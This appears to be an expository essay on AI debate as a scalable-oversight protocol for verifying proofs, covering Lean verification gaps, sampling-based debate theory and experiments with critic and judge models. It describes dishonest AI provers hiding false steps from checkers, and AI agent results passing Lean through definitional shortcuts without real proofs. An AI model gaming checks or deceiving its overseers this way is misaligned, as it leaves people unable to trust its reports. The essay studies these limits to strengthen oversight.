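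Shortcuts in definitions are harder to catch. If somebody defines a prime as any whole number greater than 1, Lean will accept a proof that 91 is prime, and the list of assumptions will look normal because every step follows from the definition. In a research project that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, a swarm of AI agents completed 71 tasks in Lean, but 34 of the results passed because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. Somebody has to read the definitions to find such a shortcut.

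### Whether the statement means what it should

Even with honest definitions, Lean checks only that the formal statement is true, not that it is the statement the mathematician meant to prove. A translator might leave out a condition, use the wrong kind of number, or impose conditions that nothing can meet. For instance, "every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true only because there are no such primes.

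Audits suggest that mismatches are common in AI translations. When researchers had models translate problems into Lean for a benchmark in 2025, an automatic check of meaning rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted. Experts then found more errors in those that passed. An audit in 2026 found hundreds of defects in existing Lean benchmarks, including wrong domains, missing assumptions and conditions that nothing could satisfy. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who cite both audits, also describe a formal result in kinetic theory, the study of gases as collections of moving particles. Lean had accepted the result, but a human reviewer noticed that it applied only to the zero function.

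These figures describe translated statements, often of benchmark problems, and don't measure how often published theorems have the wrong formal statement. They do suggest checking the formal statement for errors when a proof has passed Lean. Comparing that statement and its definitions with the original theorem is also much less work than reading the proof, because they are usually far shorter than the argument and don't get longer when the proof does. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest having people recheck a random sample of these comparisons to measure how often human and AI reviewers get them wrong.

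OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows how much can depend on the exact statement being proved. In September 2026 the company announced that its agents had proved that solutions can break down in finite time, and that Lean had checked the proof. The proof covers versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid, but most people who refer to the Navier–Stokes problem mean the versions without one. Lean can confirm a proof of a given version, but people have to decide which version they wanted. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote their account, mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report, partly to check that the formal statement matched the claim in the text.

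### The cost of translation

Translating a proof into a language a computer can check used to take years. The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, had a computer-assisted proof in 1976 but no fully formal one until 2005. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took more than a decade and was finished in 2014.

AI systems have made formalizing proofs much faster. OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof and another 17 to write it in Lean and check it. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that the formal versions of this proof and of a recent result by Anthropic's Claude on the Riemann zeta function took hours to days to produce.

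Hours are a poor measure of cost when thousands of agents work at once. OpenAI has not said what the Navier–Stokes run cost. An outside estimate, which Gusev and Bernal Neira call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, is several million to about ten million dollars at list prices, with no separate figure for the translation. Both examples are famous results on which a company had good reason to spend heavily, so they may be a poor guide to the cost of translating an ordinary paper.

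Lean cannot check a proof until someone translates it into Lean's formal language. A reader who accepted only proofs that had passed Lean would have avoided the three papers that OpenAI withdrew in October, but would also have set aside more than half of the main results in that collection, whether or not they were correct.

Once a proof is in Lean, checking only the disputed step would save little, because running the checker takes little work compared with writing the code. Checking only disputed steps would save the most on proofs still written in prose. It also avoids the risk that translation changes a claim's meaning, because it works on the claim as mathematicians write it, although a dishonest prover can still exploit ambiguous wording.

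"Every step checked" can therefore refer to two very different baselines. A language model or a person can misjudge any step, and debate has to beat the error rates above. If Lean does the checking, mistakes are mostly confined to the formal statement, its definitions and any assumptions left unproved. Once people have checked those carefully, a debate over the prose is very unlikely to let through fewer false proofs. Debate would then have an advantage only if it took less work than translating the proof into Lean, or if it could reach a verdict on proofs that nobody has translated.

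## Whether a chain of necessary steps can be checked in part

For a proof that nobody has translated into Lean, debate saves work only if the checker can leave some steps unread. That depends on the aggregator, the rule for combining subclaims into a verdict. If a claim needs only a majority of its subclaims to be true, a checker can skip most of them and still be fairly sure of the verdict. A proof needs every step to be valid, which makes skipping steps much riskier.

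### Measuring how well an error can hide

Li and colleagues compare aggregators by their fractional block sensitivity, a measure from research on how much of its input an algorithm must read. Suppose a prover has broken a claim into subclaims and labeled each one true or false. A set of subclaims is sensitive if changing the prover's labels on exactly that set would change the verdict on the claim. If the prover's verdict is wrong, the subclaims it mislabeled form a sensitive set, because correcting them gives the right verdict.

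A critic who can't tell which answers are wrong has to spread its attention. It gives each subclaim i a weight t_i of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total that meets this condition:

fbs = min (t_1 + t_2 + … + t_n)

If the critic then picks a subclaim at random in proportion to the weights, it picks a wrongly answered one with probability at least 1/fbs, whichever answers are wrong.

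In the example with 99 papers, a prover who falsely claims a majority and cites 66 papers in support must be wrong about at least 17 of them. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is therefore enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. For a two-thirds majority of a very large number of papers, the total is 4.

If all n subclaims must be true, changing any one answer changes the verdict. Each subclaim is a sensitive set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the value is n, which is 64 for the 64-step proof.

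The weights need not be equal. Suppose a claim depends on one key lemma and on a majority of the 99 papers. The lemma gets a weight of 1 and each of the 66 papers gets 1/17, for a total of about 4.9. The critic then checks the lemma about one time in five and a paper the rest of the time.

The table below is calculated from these definitions and assumes a judge who never errs. The last column gives the number of random draws, with repeats allowed, that the critic needs for a 95% chance of drawing at least one wrong answer.

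| What the prover claims | Fractional block sensitivity | Chance per draw | Draws for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 papers, with all 99 in support | 2.0 | 51% | 5 |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 66 in support | 3.9 | 26% | 11 |
| One key lemma and a majority of 99 papers, with 66 in support | 4.9 | 20% | 14 |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 50 in support | 50 | 2% | 149 |
| All 64 steps of a proof are valid | 64 | 1.6% | 191 |

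A critic who never repeats a step does better on the proof, but has to read nearly all of it. Reading k different steps finds a single false one with probability k/64, so the critic must read 61 steps for a 95% chance of finding it. With a perfect judge, a proof with one false step is accepted with probability equal to the share of steps left unread. For a million steps, a 95% chance requires reading 950,000 of them, while 11 draws are still enough for a two-thirds majority of a million papers.

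The value also depends on which side makes the claim. If someone claims that a proof fails because step 39 is false and the other 63 steps are valid, the claim has a value of 1, since only changing the answer for step 39 would make the proof valid. It takes one check to confirm an error but 64 to rule out errors. Debate relies on this difference, but someone must first find the false step.

### A protocol that samples instead of searching

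Li and colleagues turn the weights into a debate. Both sides first agree on an aggregator, a number of levels d and a limit ρ on the fractional block sensitivity. The debate then runs as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. If the aggregator does not turn these answers into the prover's own verdict on the claim, the prover loses.
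3. The critic computes the weights. If their total exceeds ρ, the prover loses for relying on too sensitive an argument.
4. Otherwise, the critic draws one subclaim at random in proportion to the weights, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
5. After d rounds, the judge rules on the single small claim that is left. The prover wins if its answer matches the ruling.

In the original recursive debate, the critic had to work out which subclaim was false, but here it only has to understand how the claim depends on its parts. If ρ and d are small, a prover gains little by choosing subclaims that nobody can settle, because the critic doesn't try to settle them.

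The guarantee follows from applying the same argument at each level. Suppose the prover's answer to the current claim is wrong and the prover has passed both checks. Its wrong answers to the subclaims then form a sensitive set, so their weights add up to at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ. The critic therefore draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, and the prover enters the next round defending another wrong answer. This happens in all d rounds with probability at least ρ^−d, and when it does, the judge rules on a wrong answer and the prover loses. If the prover fails a check, it loses sooner.

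An honest prover always wins if it can answer every subclaim and stay within the limit, so repeating the debate adds no false rejections. Li and colleagues show that false acceptance becomes very unlikely when the number of runs is proportional to ρ^d × log n, where n is the length of the question. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

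How much reading the protocol saves depends on how ρ^d compares with the number of smallest claims. Take a three-level argument in which every claim rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 subclaims. It has 99³, or 970,299, smallest claims. With ρ = 4, each run catches a false main claim with probability at least 1/64, so 191 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. That takes 191 rulings, compared with almost a million to check every smallest claim. The 64-step proof, with four subclaims per claim and three levels, also has ρ = 4 and needs 191 runs, but checking every step would take only 64 rulings.

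Dividing the proof differently does not reduce ρ^d. Two subclaims per claim over six levels gives 2^6 = 64, eight subclaims per claim over two levels gives 8² = 64, and 64 subclaims on a single level also gives 64. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a way to decompose any checkable argument by splitting the record of the check into halves, then splitting each half, and so on. Each claim is true only if both of its halves are, so ρ is 2. A record of T entries has log₂ T levels, so ρ^d is T, the length of the whole record.

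A stricter limit doesn't help with proofs either. If the limit ρ is below 4, the prover loses every debate about a correct proof broken into quarters. In the RSA-2048 example, the prover's argument stays within a limit of 2 in every round, but it has so many rounds that the guaranteed chance of catching the prover is negligible.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said that an argument has to be both stable and compact, and that one can be traded for the other. She said that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree yields evidence about which debater is dishonest. The number ρ^d roughly measures this speed.

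### Why a cleverer protocol would not help

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. Suppose all the steps in the 64-step proof are valid and a checker examines at most m of them, however it chooses them. Its chances of examining each of the 64 steps add up to at most m, so for at least one step the chance is m/64 or less. If we make that step false, the checker behaves as before unless it examines that step, so its chance of accepting the proof changes by at most m/64.

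A checker that is right at least 95% of the time must accept the valid proof with probability at least 95% and the flawed one with probability at most 5%. These probabilities differ by at least 90 percentage points, so m, the number of steps read, must be at least 0.9 × 64 = 57.6, which rounds up to 58. A checker that never rejects a valid proof must read at least 61 steps, and reading 61 at random without repeats is enough.

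In general, if every aggregator in a tree with d levels has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that errs with probability at most ε, for some ε below 1/2, must make at least

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

queries about the smallest claims. The sampling protocol needs a similar number, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The checker in this theorem has considerable advantages. It sees the whole tree in advance, can choose each query in light of earlier answers, and can question the prover as much as it likes.

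One assumption is that the smallest claims are all different. If 64 branches ended in the same question, a single ruling would settle them all. Real proofs reuse lemmas, but Li and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that counts each distinct question once. For a proof, the minimum then depends on the number of distinct steps.

The other assumption is that judgment is a black box. The checker can ask whether a step is valid but can't find out any other way, such as from the validity of neighbouring steps. In mathematics, there are often other ways to check a step. A critic can test a lemma on small cases, or notice that an argument would prove something known to be false.

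Critics can also guess where accidental errors are likely to be, such as in the hard parts that the First Proof referees found too thinly argued. If 90% of serious errors were in the ten hardest steps of a 64-step proof, reading those ten would catch 90% of them, while reading ten random steps would catch about 16%. This helps with accidental errors, but the theorem describes the worst case, in which the prover puts the false step where the critic won't look.

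A real prover has limited computing power, and the critic can solve the same problems it can. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could exploit this to get past the limit, and nobody has yet used it to build a better protocol.

### Whose reading the bound counts

The lower bound is consistent with the figure of about 20 queries that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for an input of a million bits, because that figure covers only the judge's queries. Li and colleagues treat the critic and the judge as one checker and count the queries of both. For a million steps that must all be valid, the judge may need to read only a few dozen bits, but the critic and judge together still need close to a million queries.

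Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate would reduce the judge's queries about a decomposition tree to one. But the protocol's running time would still grow with the total number of smallest claims in the tree, which they call infeasible in most cases. A written proof is an exception, because an AI critic can go through every step, even if there are a million. The critic is then doing the exhaustive check in the judge's place.

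Moving the work of checking every step from an expert to an AI critic may still be worthwhile, since an expert's hour costs far more than an hour of computing. The judge can also correct the critic's false alarms by ruling that a disputed step is valid. But when a proof passes because the critic had no objection, the evidence for it is that an AI system read every step and found nothing wrong. An AI verifier provides the same evidence without a debate.

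### Several derivations of one result

Three possible ways around the limit are meant to make the argument depend less on any single step. The simplest is to prove the result in more than one way. If a theorem has three unrelated proofs, an error in one does not undermine the theorem. If each proof had an independent 20% chance of containing a fatal error, all three would fail only 0.8% of the time.

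Having three proofs makes a theorem more credible but no quicker to check. Suppose the theorem is false and each proof has 64 steps. Each proof must then contain a false step, so at least 3 of the 192 steps are false. A randomly chosen step is therefore false with probability at least 3/192, or 1/64, the same as for a single proof. The reader might as well choose one proof and read all of it.

The example with 99 papers looks better because it assumes that the judge can rule on a whole paper at once. A judge who could rule on a whole proof at once would not need to break it into steps.

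Adding evidence below each step doesn't help either. Brown-Cohen and Irving's majority vote over independent pieces of evidence makes an argument stable under their 2025 definition, but it doesn't make a chain stable under the corrected definition. Any rule whose verdict can change has a fractional block sensitivity of at least 1, and in the lower-bound proof these sensitivities multiply from one level to the next. A tree that contains a chain of 64 necessary steps therefore has a fractional block sensitivity of at least 64, whatever lies below the steps.

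Derivations may also share errors, as happened with the three papers OpenAI withdrew. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* tries to formalise this problem for the majority vote, though its author says no specialist has checked it.

Few ordinary proofs qualify in any case, because a new and difficult theorem usually has only one.

### Spreading an error through the whole text

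A more ambitious approach is the probabilistically checkable proof, in which the prover encodes its argument so that one false step corrupts most of the encoded text. The checker then reads a few random places and will probably find an error.

The main tool is the fact that a polynomial of degree 63 or less has at most 63 zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Each step of the 64-step proof gets an error value, which is 0 if the step is valid and nonzero if it isn't. Some polynomial of degree 63 or less passes through all 64 values. If all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by the prime 1,000,003, the polynomial has a value at each of 1,000,003 points, but only the first 64 correspond to steps.

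If every step is valid, the polynomial is zero at all of these points. If only step 39 is false, the polynomial is zero at the other 63 steps and nowhere else. A checker who looks at one random point therefore misses the error with probability 63/1,000,003, or less than 0.01%. A checker who looks at one random step instead would miss it 98.4% of the time. A complete construction also has to test whether the prover used a polynomial and whether that polynomial encodes the right proof, but these tests require checking only a few random places.

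The difficulty is working out the error at a point that doesn't correspond to any step, such as point 777,777 when the proof has only 64 steps. This is possible in a formal language because the rule for a valid step can be written as an equation in the proof's symbols, and the checker can put the encoded symbols for any point into that equation. A mathematician reading a prose proof has no such equation. She can only judge the 64 actual steps, and the method was supposed to avoid checking all of them.

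Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could adapt such methods to human judgment, because that would essentially require reading the code that implements human judgment. The same obstacle affects IP = PSPACE, the theorem that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE.

Irving mentioned the trick in the discussion of prover-estimator debate. He explained that the theory requires the prover to know the answers to its own subclaims partly to rule out this trick. Without that requirement, a prover could extend any problem to polynomials of this kind and always have plenty of independent evidence, consisting of answers it doesn't know.

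An ordinary proof qualifies only after somebody has written it in a formal language, and by then Lean can check every step anyway.

### One prover and no opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, look for protocols without a critic, in which a single untrusted prover convinces a weak checker and some steps depend on a black box such as human judgment. They object that debate requires two equally capable AI systems, at least one of which tells the truth, which they think may be unrealistic.

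Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no such protocol can work for every computation. Chen and colleagues cite this proof and explain that if the result depends on every answer from the black box being correct, the checker has to verify every answer. A chain of necessary steps is such a case, so the obstacle that Li and colleagues found in debate also exists without a second debater.

Chen and colleagues therefore add conditions, the first of which is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the judge's answers are wrong. In their simplest protocol for robust computations, the prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question for the judge with its answer. It sends the checker a hash of the list, so that it can't change any entry later. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation, run with the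 listed answers, reaches the claimed result. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random, and the judge checks those answers.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance that every pick misses them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%, and repeating the protocol lowers it further. If fewer are wrong, the result is correct anyway. With ε = 10%, the judge answers 20 questions whether the list has a thousand entries or a million. This version assumes that the prover lacks the computing power to break the cryptography. The paper also gives versions that hold against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the checker must do more work.

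For the 64-step proof, one wrong answer changes the result, so ε must be below 1/64. The formula then requires more than 128 random checks, twice the number of steps. Li and colleagues point out that robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, in which the critic gives every question the same weight. A claim that depends on one key lemma and a majority of 99 papers is not robust, because an error in the lemma alone can overturn the claim. Their protocol can still handle such a claim by checking the lemma more often.

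Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against a judge's occasional mistakes, but doesn't make a false step easier to find by sampling. Suppose five people rule on each of the 64 steps, giving 320 answers. A prover can hide a false step by misreporting three of them, or 0.9%. With one ruling per step, it had to misreport 1 of 64, or 1.6%, so a randomly checked answer is now less likely to expose the lie.

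Even the task that Chen and colleagues use as motivation may not be robust. They describe training a model to write a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Taken literally, such a contract is another chain of necessary parts, because one bad clause can ruin it. They leave open which realistic tasks meet the robustness condition and whether the protocols would be efficient in practice.

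The second condition replaces robustness with a requirement that the black box behave like a low-degree polynomial, as in the encoding of a proof. The prover commits to two polynomials, one that encodes its questions and one that encodes the answers. The checker picks a random point, reads both polynomials there and queries the black box to check whether the answer fits the question. One query is enough, even if the result depends on every answer.

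This fails for human judgment for the same reason as before, since the random point almost never corresponds to a question a person could understand. Chen and colleagues have databases in mind, because any table of yes-or-no entries can be extended to a polynomial in a standard way. A proof might qualify if its only uncertain parts were references to a fixed table of known results and all the reasoning between them were formal. But each evaluation of the extended table, which counts as one query in the theorem, generally requires combining all the entries. Whoever maintains the table would have to do that work and be trustworthy.

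Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating mathematics separately. They distinguish claims that depend very precisely on individual subclaims, such as mathematical proofs, from claims that don't, such as conclusions from noisy experiments. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems fall into one of these two groups. If that holds, future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. Proofs that exist only in prose would belong to the first group but would still need to be formalized in Lean.

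## Whether critics find the errors and judges rule correctly

Until someone writes a proof in Lean, a debate about it relies on the critic to find the false step and the judge to rule on it correctly. The theorems assume that both do. Suppose a critic names the false step in 75% of flawed proofs, and the judge upholds 90% of those objections. The debate then catches 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5% of the flawed proofs. Recent experiments with language models give some idea of both rates, although nearly all of them use programs, puzzles or final answers instead of proofs.

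### Consultancy, the usual baseline

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, a weaker judge may question it, and nobody argues the other side. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Michael and colleagues introduced the format in 2023 as a baseline for debate. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opposing debater probably helped.

The strength of consultancy as a baseline depends on who chooses the answer the consultant defends. In the early experiments, researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate than with debate. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer, which makes the baseline harder to beat because a capable model is often right.

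*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate had a smaller advantage on these tasks than in experiments where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. The models are long out of date, but the distinction still matters for proofs, because the judge of a proof can see everything the debaters see and lacks only the time or skill to check it.

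### Experiments on code, logic and mathematics

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this situation on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A program was correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer was correct if it exactly matched the target grid.

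The prover wrote a solution. The critic, running on the same model, read it and decided whether to agree. Both then wrote two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the prover defended its solution without a critic. In two shorter versions, the judge saw either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's first message.

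This is a mild form of debate, because the critic may agree and both sides can win. A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments commented, "it just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The researchers replied that they also wanted to test debates in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a rewritten post from June, adds mathematics. It covers more than 700 problems for each pair of models, scored by the final answer.

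The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of two F1 scores. The first combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The second does the same for rejections and wrong answers. Macro-F1 penalises a judge who always gives the same verdict. For example, a judge who accepted every answer from Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378.

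| Task | Prover and critic | Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
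| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by a statistically significant margin in five of the eight rows: both logic rows, Qwen3.5-122B on code and maths, and gpt-oss-120B on maths. The size of the gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, Qwen3.5-35B did better on code under consultancy, and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

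The gains in mathematics look weaker next to the "solution alone" column. That format is the closest of the four to an ordinary AI verifier, since one model reads the whole solution and gives a verdict. Solution alone matched or beat full debate for two of the three pairs. Consultancy scored much lower than solution alone in all three maths rows, so part of debate's advantage over consultancy comes from how badly consultancy did. In transcripts from the less capable models, Elasky and colleagues found that a consultant's speeches led judges to agree with wrong answers far more often.

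The maths scores also don't measure proof checking. In May the researchers had left mathematics out because a final answer can be right when the reasoning is wrong, and they gave two examples from trial debates. In the first, the prover gave a wrong answer of 300 to a problem about giving candy to 25 students. The critic confirmed the arithmetic without testing whether the prover had interpreted the problem correctly. In the second, about an inequality for sequences, the answer was right but depended on a claim about which sequence was the extreme case. The critic accepted this claim and then checked the arithmetic. A final-answer test counts the second debate as a success, even though the critic did not check the most important step.

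Critics might do better on written proofs, where they can attack the prover's reasoning directly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) notes that verification is much harder when the critic has to derive the answer itself than when it only has to point out a local logical error.

In February, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results for debate, which did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the answers did at least as well as either method. They attributed the results to judges endorsing plausible arguments when both sides were wrong. On one set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the solution alone.

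The researchers later traced that increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. For example, one task asked for a list of dates that included both endpoints, but its test expected one date fewer. Both debaters wrote reasonable programs, the judge accepted them, and the faulty test counted this as a mistake by the judge.

### How many errors the critics caught

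The May paper reports how often each critic agreed or disagreed with correct and wrong solutions. From these figures, we can calculate that Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 78% of the wrong solutions it saw, Qwen3.5-122B 73%, Qwen3.5-35B 63%, Opus 4.6 49% and gpt-oss-120B 47%. Qwen3.5-35B objected to 16% of correct solutions, and the other four critics each objected to fewer than 5%.

Even these figures may overstate how well critics find errors, because a critic can reject a wrong solution without finding the error in it. In a dispute over a proof, the critic would have to find it.

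When critics missed an error, they had usually accepted the prover's framing of the problem. Elasky and colleagues call this "frame inheritance" and report it in 85–100% of the misses reviewed. On the grid puzzles, for instance, a critic might check that the prover had applied its proposed rule correctly without checking whether the rule fitted the examples. Claude Opus labelled the misses and people have not yet checked its labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

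Critics raised false objections mostly about code. One critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that updated a counter, and concluded that the program gave the wrong output. When the prover pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the faulty trace. A judge who doesn't run the program can easily find such a trace convincing. Critics raised hardly any false objections on the grid puzzles, where anyone can compare a proposed rule with several examples.

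The next table shows how these mistakes affected the verdicts. Each figure is a share of all solutions, correct and wrong together.

| Judge and task | Wrong solutions accepted: solution alone | Consultancy | Full debate | Correct solutions rejected: solution alone | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 13.3% | 18.3% | 8.3% | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.5, logic | 16.0% | 27.7% | 18.5% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
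| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 17.0% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 13.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 11.3% | 13.3%* | 14.9% | 13.8% | 7.5% |

\* This figure comes from a somewhat larger set of problems than the others in its row.

Three of the judges accepted clearly fewer wrong solutions after a debate than after consultancy, but only two accepted clearly fewer than when they saw the solution alone. Opus 4.5 accepted three more wrong solutions after a debate than without one, but it rejected one correct solution instead of 25, so its verdicts were much better overall. Qwen3-4B accepted about 35 more wrong programs after a debate. The five judges still accepted between 22% and 47% of the wrong solutions after a full debate.

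### Judges who check and judges who repeat

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold: the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing in May. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge working alone, and the Qwen3.5-35B critic was only 0.7 points better. They call this a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

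They also tried a stronger judge on code, replacing Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, which was already the critic. The score for judging the solution alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while the score for full debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. Anyone who trusted the larger model could therefore get most of the benefit by using it as an ordinary verifier, so debate is more useful when only the smaller model is trustworthy.

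In one programming problem, a critic's objection helped the judge catch an error. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the prover's program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge ran the sample inputs and a trivial case, then accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried a tree with three nodes, found that the total could not be less than 5, and rejected the program.

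In another problem, the gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The judge replied with a table that showed the program handling this case separately, although the program had no line that did so, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Reviews of the judges' correct verdicts found the same difference. The three judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in 78–100% of these verdicts, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% without a critic but in only 16–31% with one.

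The June update gives less favorable evidence about the successful judges. For Qwen3.5-35B, recall (the share of relevant cases a judge gets right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the difference. But Elasky and colleagues now think the judges are probably "just rubber stamping" the critic. A judge can write out a calculation and still reach the conclusion the critic led it to. If judges are rubber stamping, they add little protection against the critic's errors, and a debate is about as reliable as its critic.

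The critic and judge in every pair came from the same family, so they may also have shared blind spots. The researchers planned to test pairs from different families.

People may make better use of a debate than weaker AI models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' opinions before and after a debate, to avoid crediting debate for answers they already knew. People corrected their judgments and the weaker models did not. Verdicts were more reliable when judges were very confident after the debate, and judges who started out less confident benefited more.

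A more capable judge helps too. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that judges with greater general ability did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper assumed that both debaters would argue their sides in earnest.

Judges can also make mistakes that neither debater suggested. In one debate, the prover and the critic both correctly said that a program worked. The judge overruled them because of a supposed bug that the program explicitly guarded against. Checking only disputed subclaims would have avoided this false rejection, because there was no dispute for the judge to rule on.

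In the five rows of the first table where debate beat consultancy, the critic's first message alone produced between 70% and 112% of the gain from a full debate. Later speeches rarely changed the verdict. But in those speeches the two sides argued about the whole solution, and no rule made them narrow their disagreement, so a longer dispute over a proof could still be useful.

### A judge who can check a few facts

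Giving a judge a limited ability to verify claims can make its verdicts worse. In one small experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three fictional worlds, with one copy defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The debaters had a page-long description of the world. The judge did not, but it could ask another model a limited number of questions about whether the description supported a claim. Each question was debated three times, so each figure below covers 318 debates.

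| Questions allowed | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With twenty questions, the larger judge made no mistakes, but that test covered only 39 debates.

The larger judge ruled correctly on some debates without asking questions, but incorrectly when it asked them. In about 60% of these debates, the model answering the questions had called a true or nearly true statement by the honest side false. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed". The model answered "no", which counted against the honest side.

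The smaller judge usually failed in another way. In about 80% of its failures, it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side, then took that as support for that side's answer.

The first problem may come from the experiment's setup, as the experimenter acknowledges. The second is harder to dismiss, because in dispute-only checking the judge also has to draw the right conclusion about a large claim from a reliable answer about a small one.

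### A step apart from its proof

A judge who sees only the disputed step of a proof may not have enough information to rule on it. The false proof that 1 = 2 divides by a − b, which is zero. A judge who sees only that step might assume that a − b isn't zero and accept the division. If the judge instead rejects the step because it doesn't show that a − b is nonzero, they would also reject it in a correct proof that ruled out zero ten pages earlier.

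Notation causes similar trouble. Mathematicians often write C for a constant whose exact value doesn't matter, and let it stand for different constants on different lines. Suppose a lemma shows that an error is at most C/n, and the disputed step concludes that the error shrinks to zero as n grows. The step looks the same whether or not C depends on n. It is valid if C is the same for every n, but if C equals 2n in the lemma, the bound is always 2 and the error need not shrink.

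A step can also be true without supporting the claim above it. Suppose a prover claims that 36 is divisible by 24 because it is divisible by 4 and by 6. Both subclaims are true, so the prover wins whichever one the critic disputes, even though the main claim is false. The error is in the unstated rule that any number divisible by 4 and 6 is divisible by 24. If the prover has to state this rule as a third subclaim, the critic can refute it with the number 12.

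The protocols address part of this problem. With cross-examination, the judge also sees the earlier entries that the critic names, and can ask whether the step follows from them instead of whether it is true by itself. The sampling protocol of Li and colleagues checks that the prover's subclaims produce its verdict on the main claim. However, both sides must first have the right rule for how the main claim depends on its subclaims, and for a prose proof somebody has to work out that rule.

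The critic must also be able to add context, because a dishonest prover could leave out the line that sets a equal to b. This gives the judge more to read. If a step takes two pages of definitions to understand, the judge must read two pages to make one ruling, which is still far less than a hundred-page proof. Someone who reads the whole proof in order learns the definitions once and can use them for every later step.

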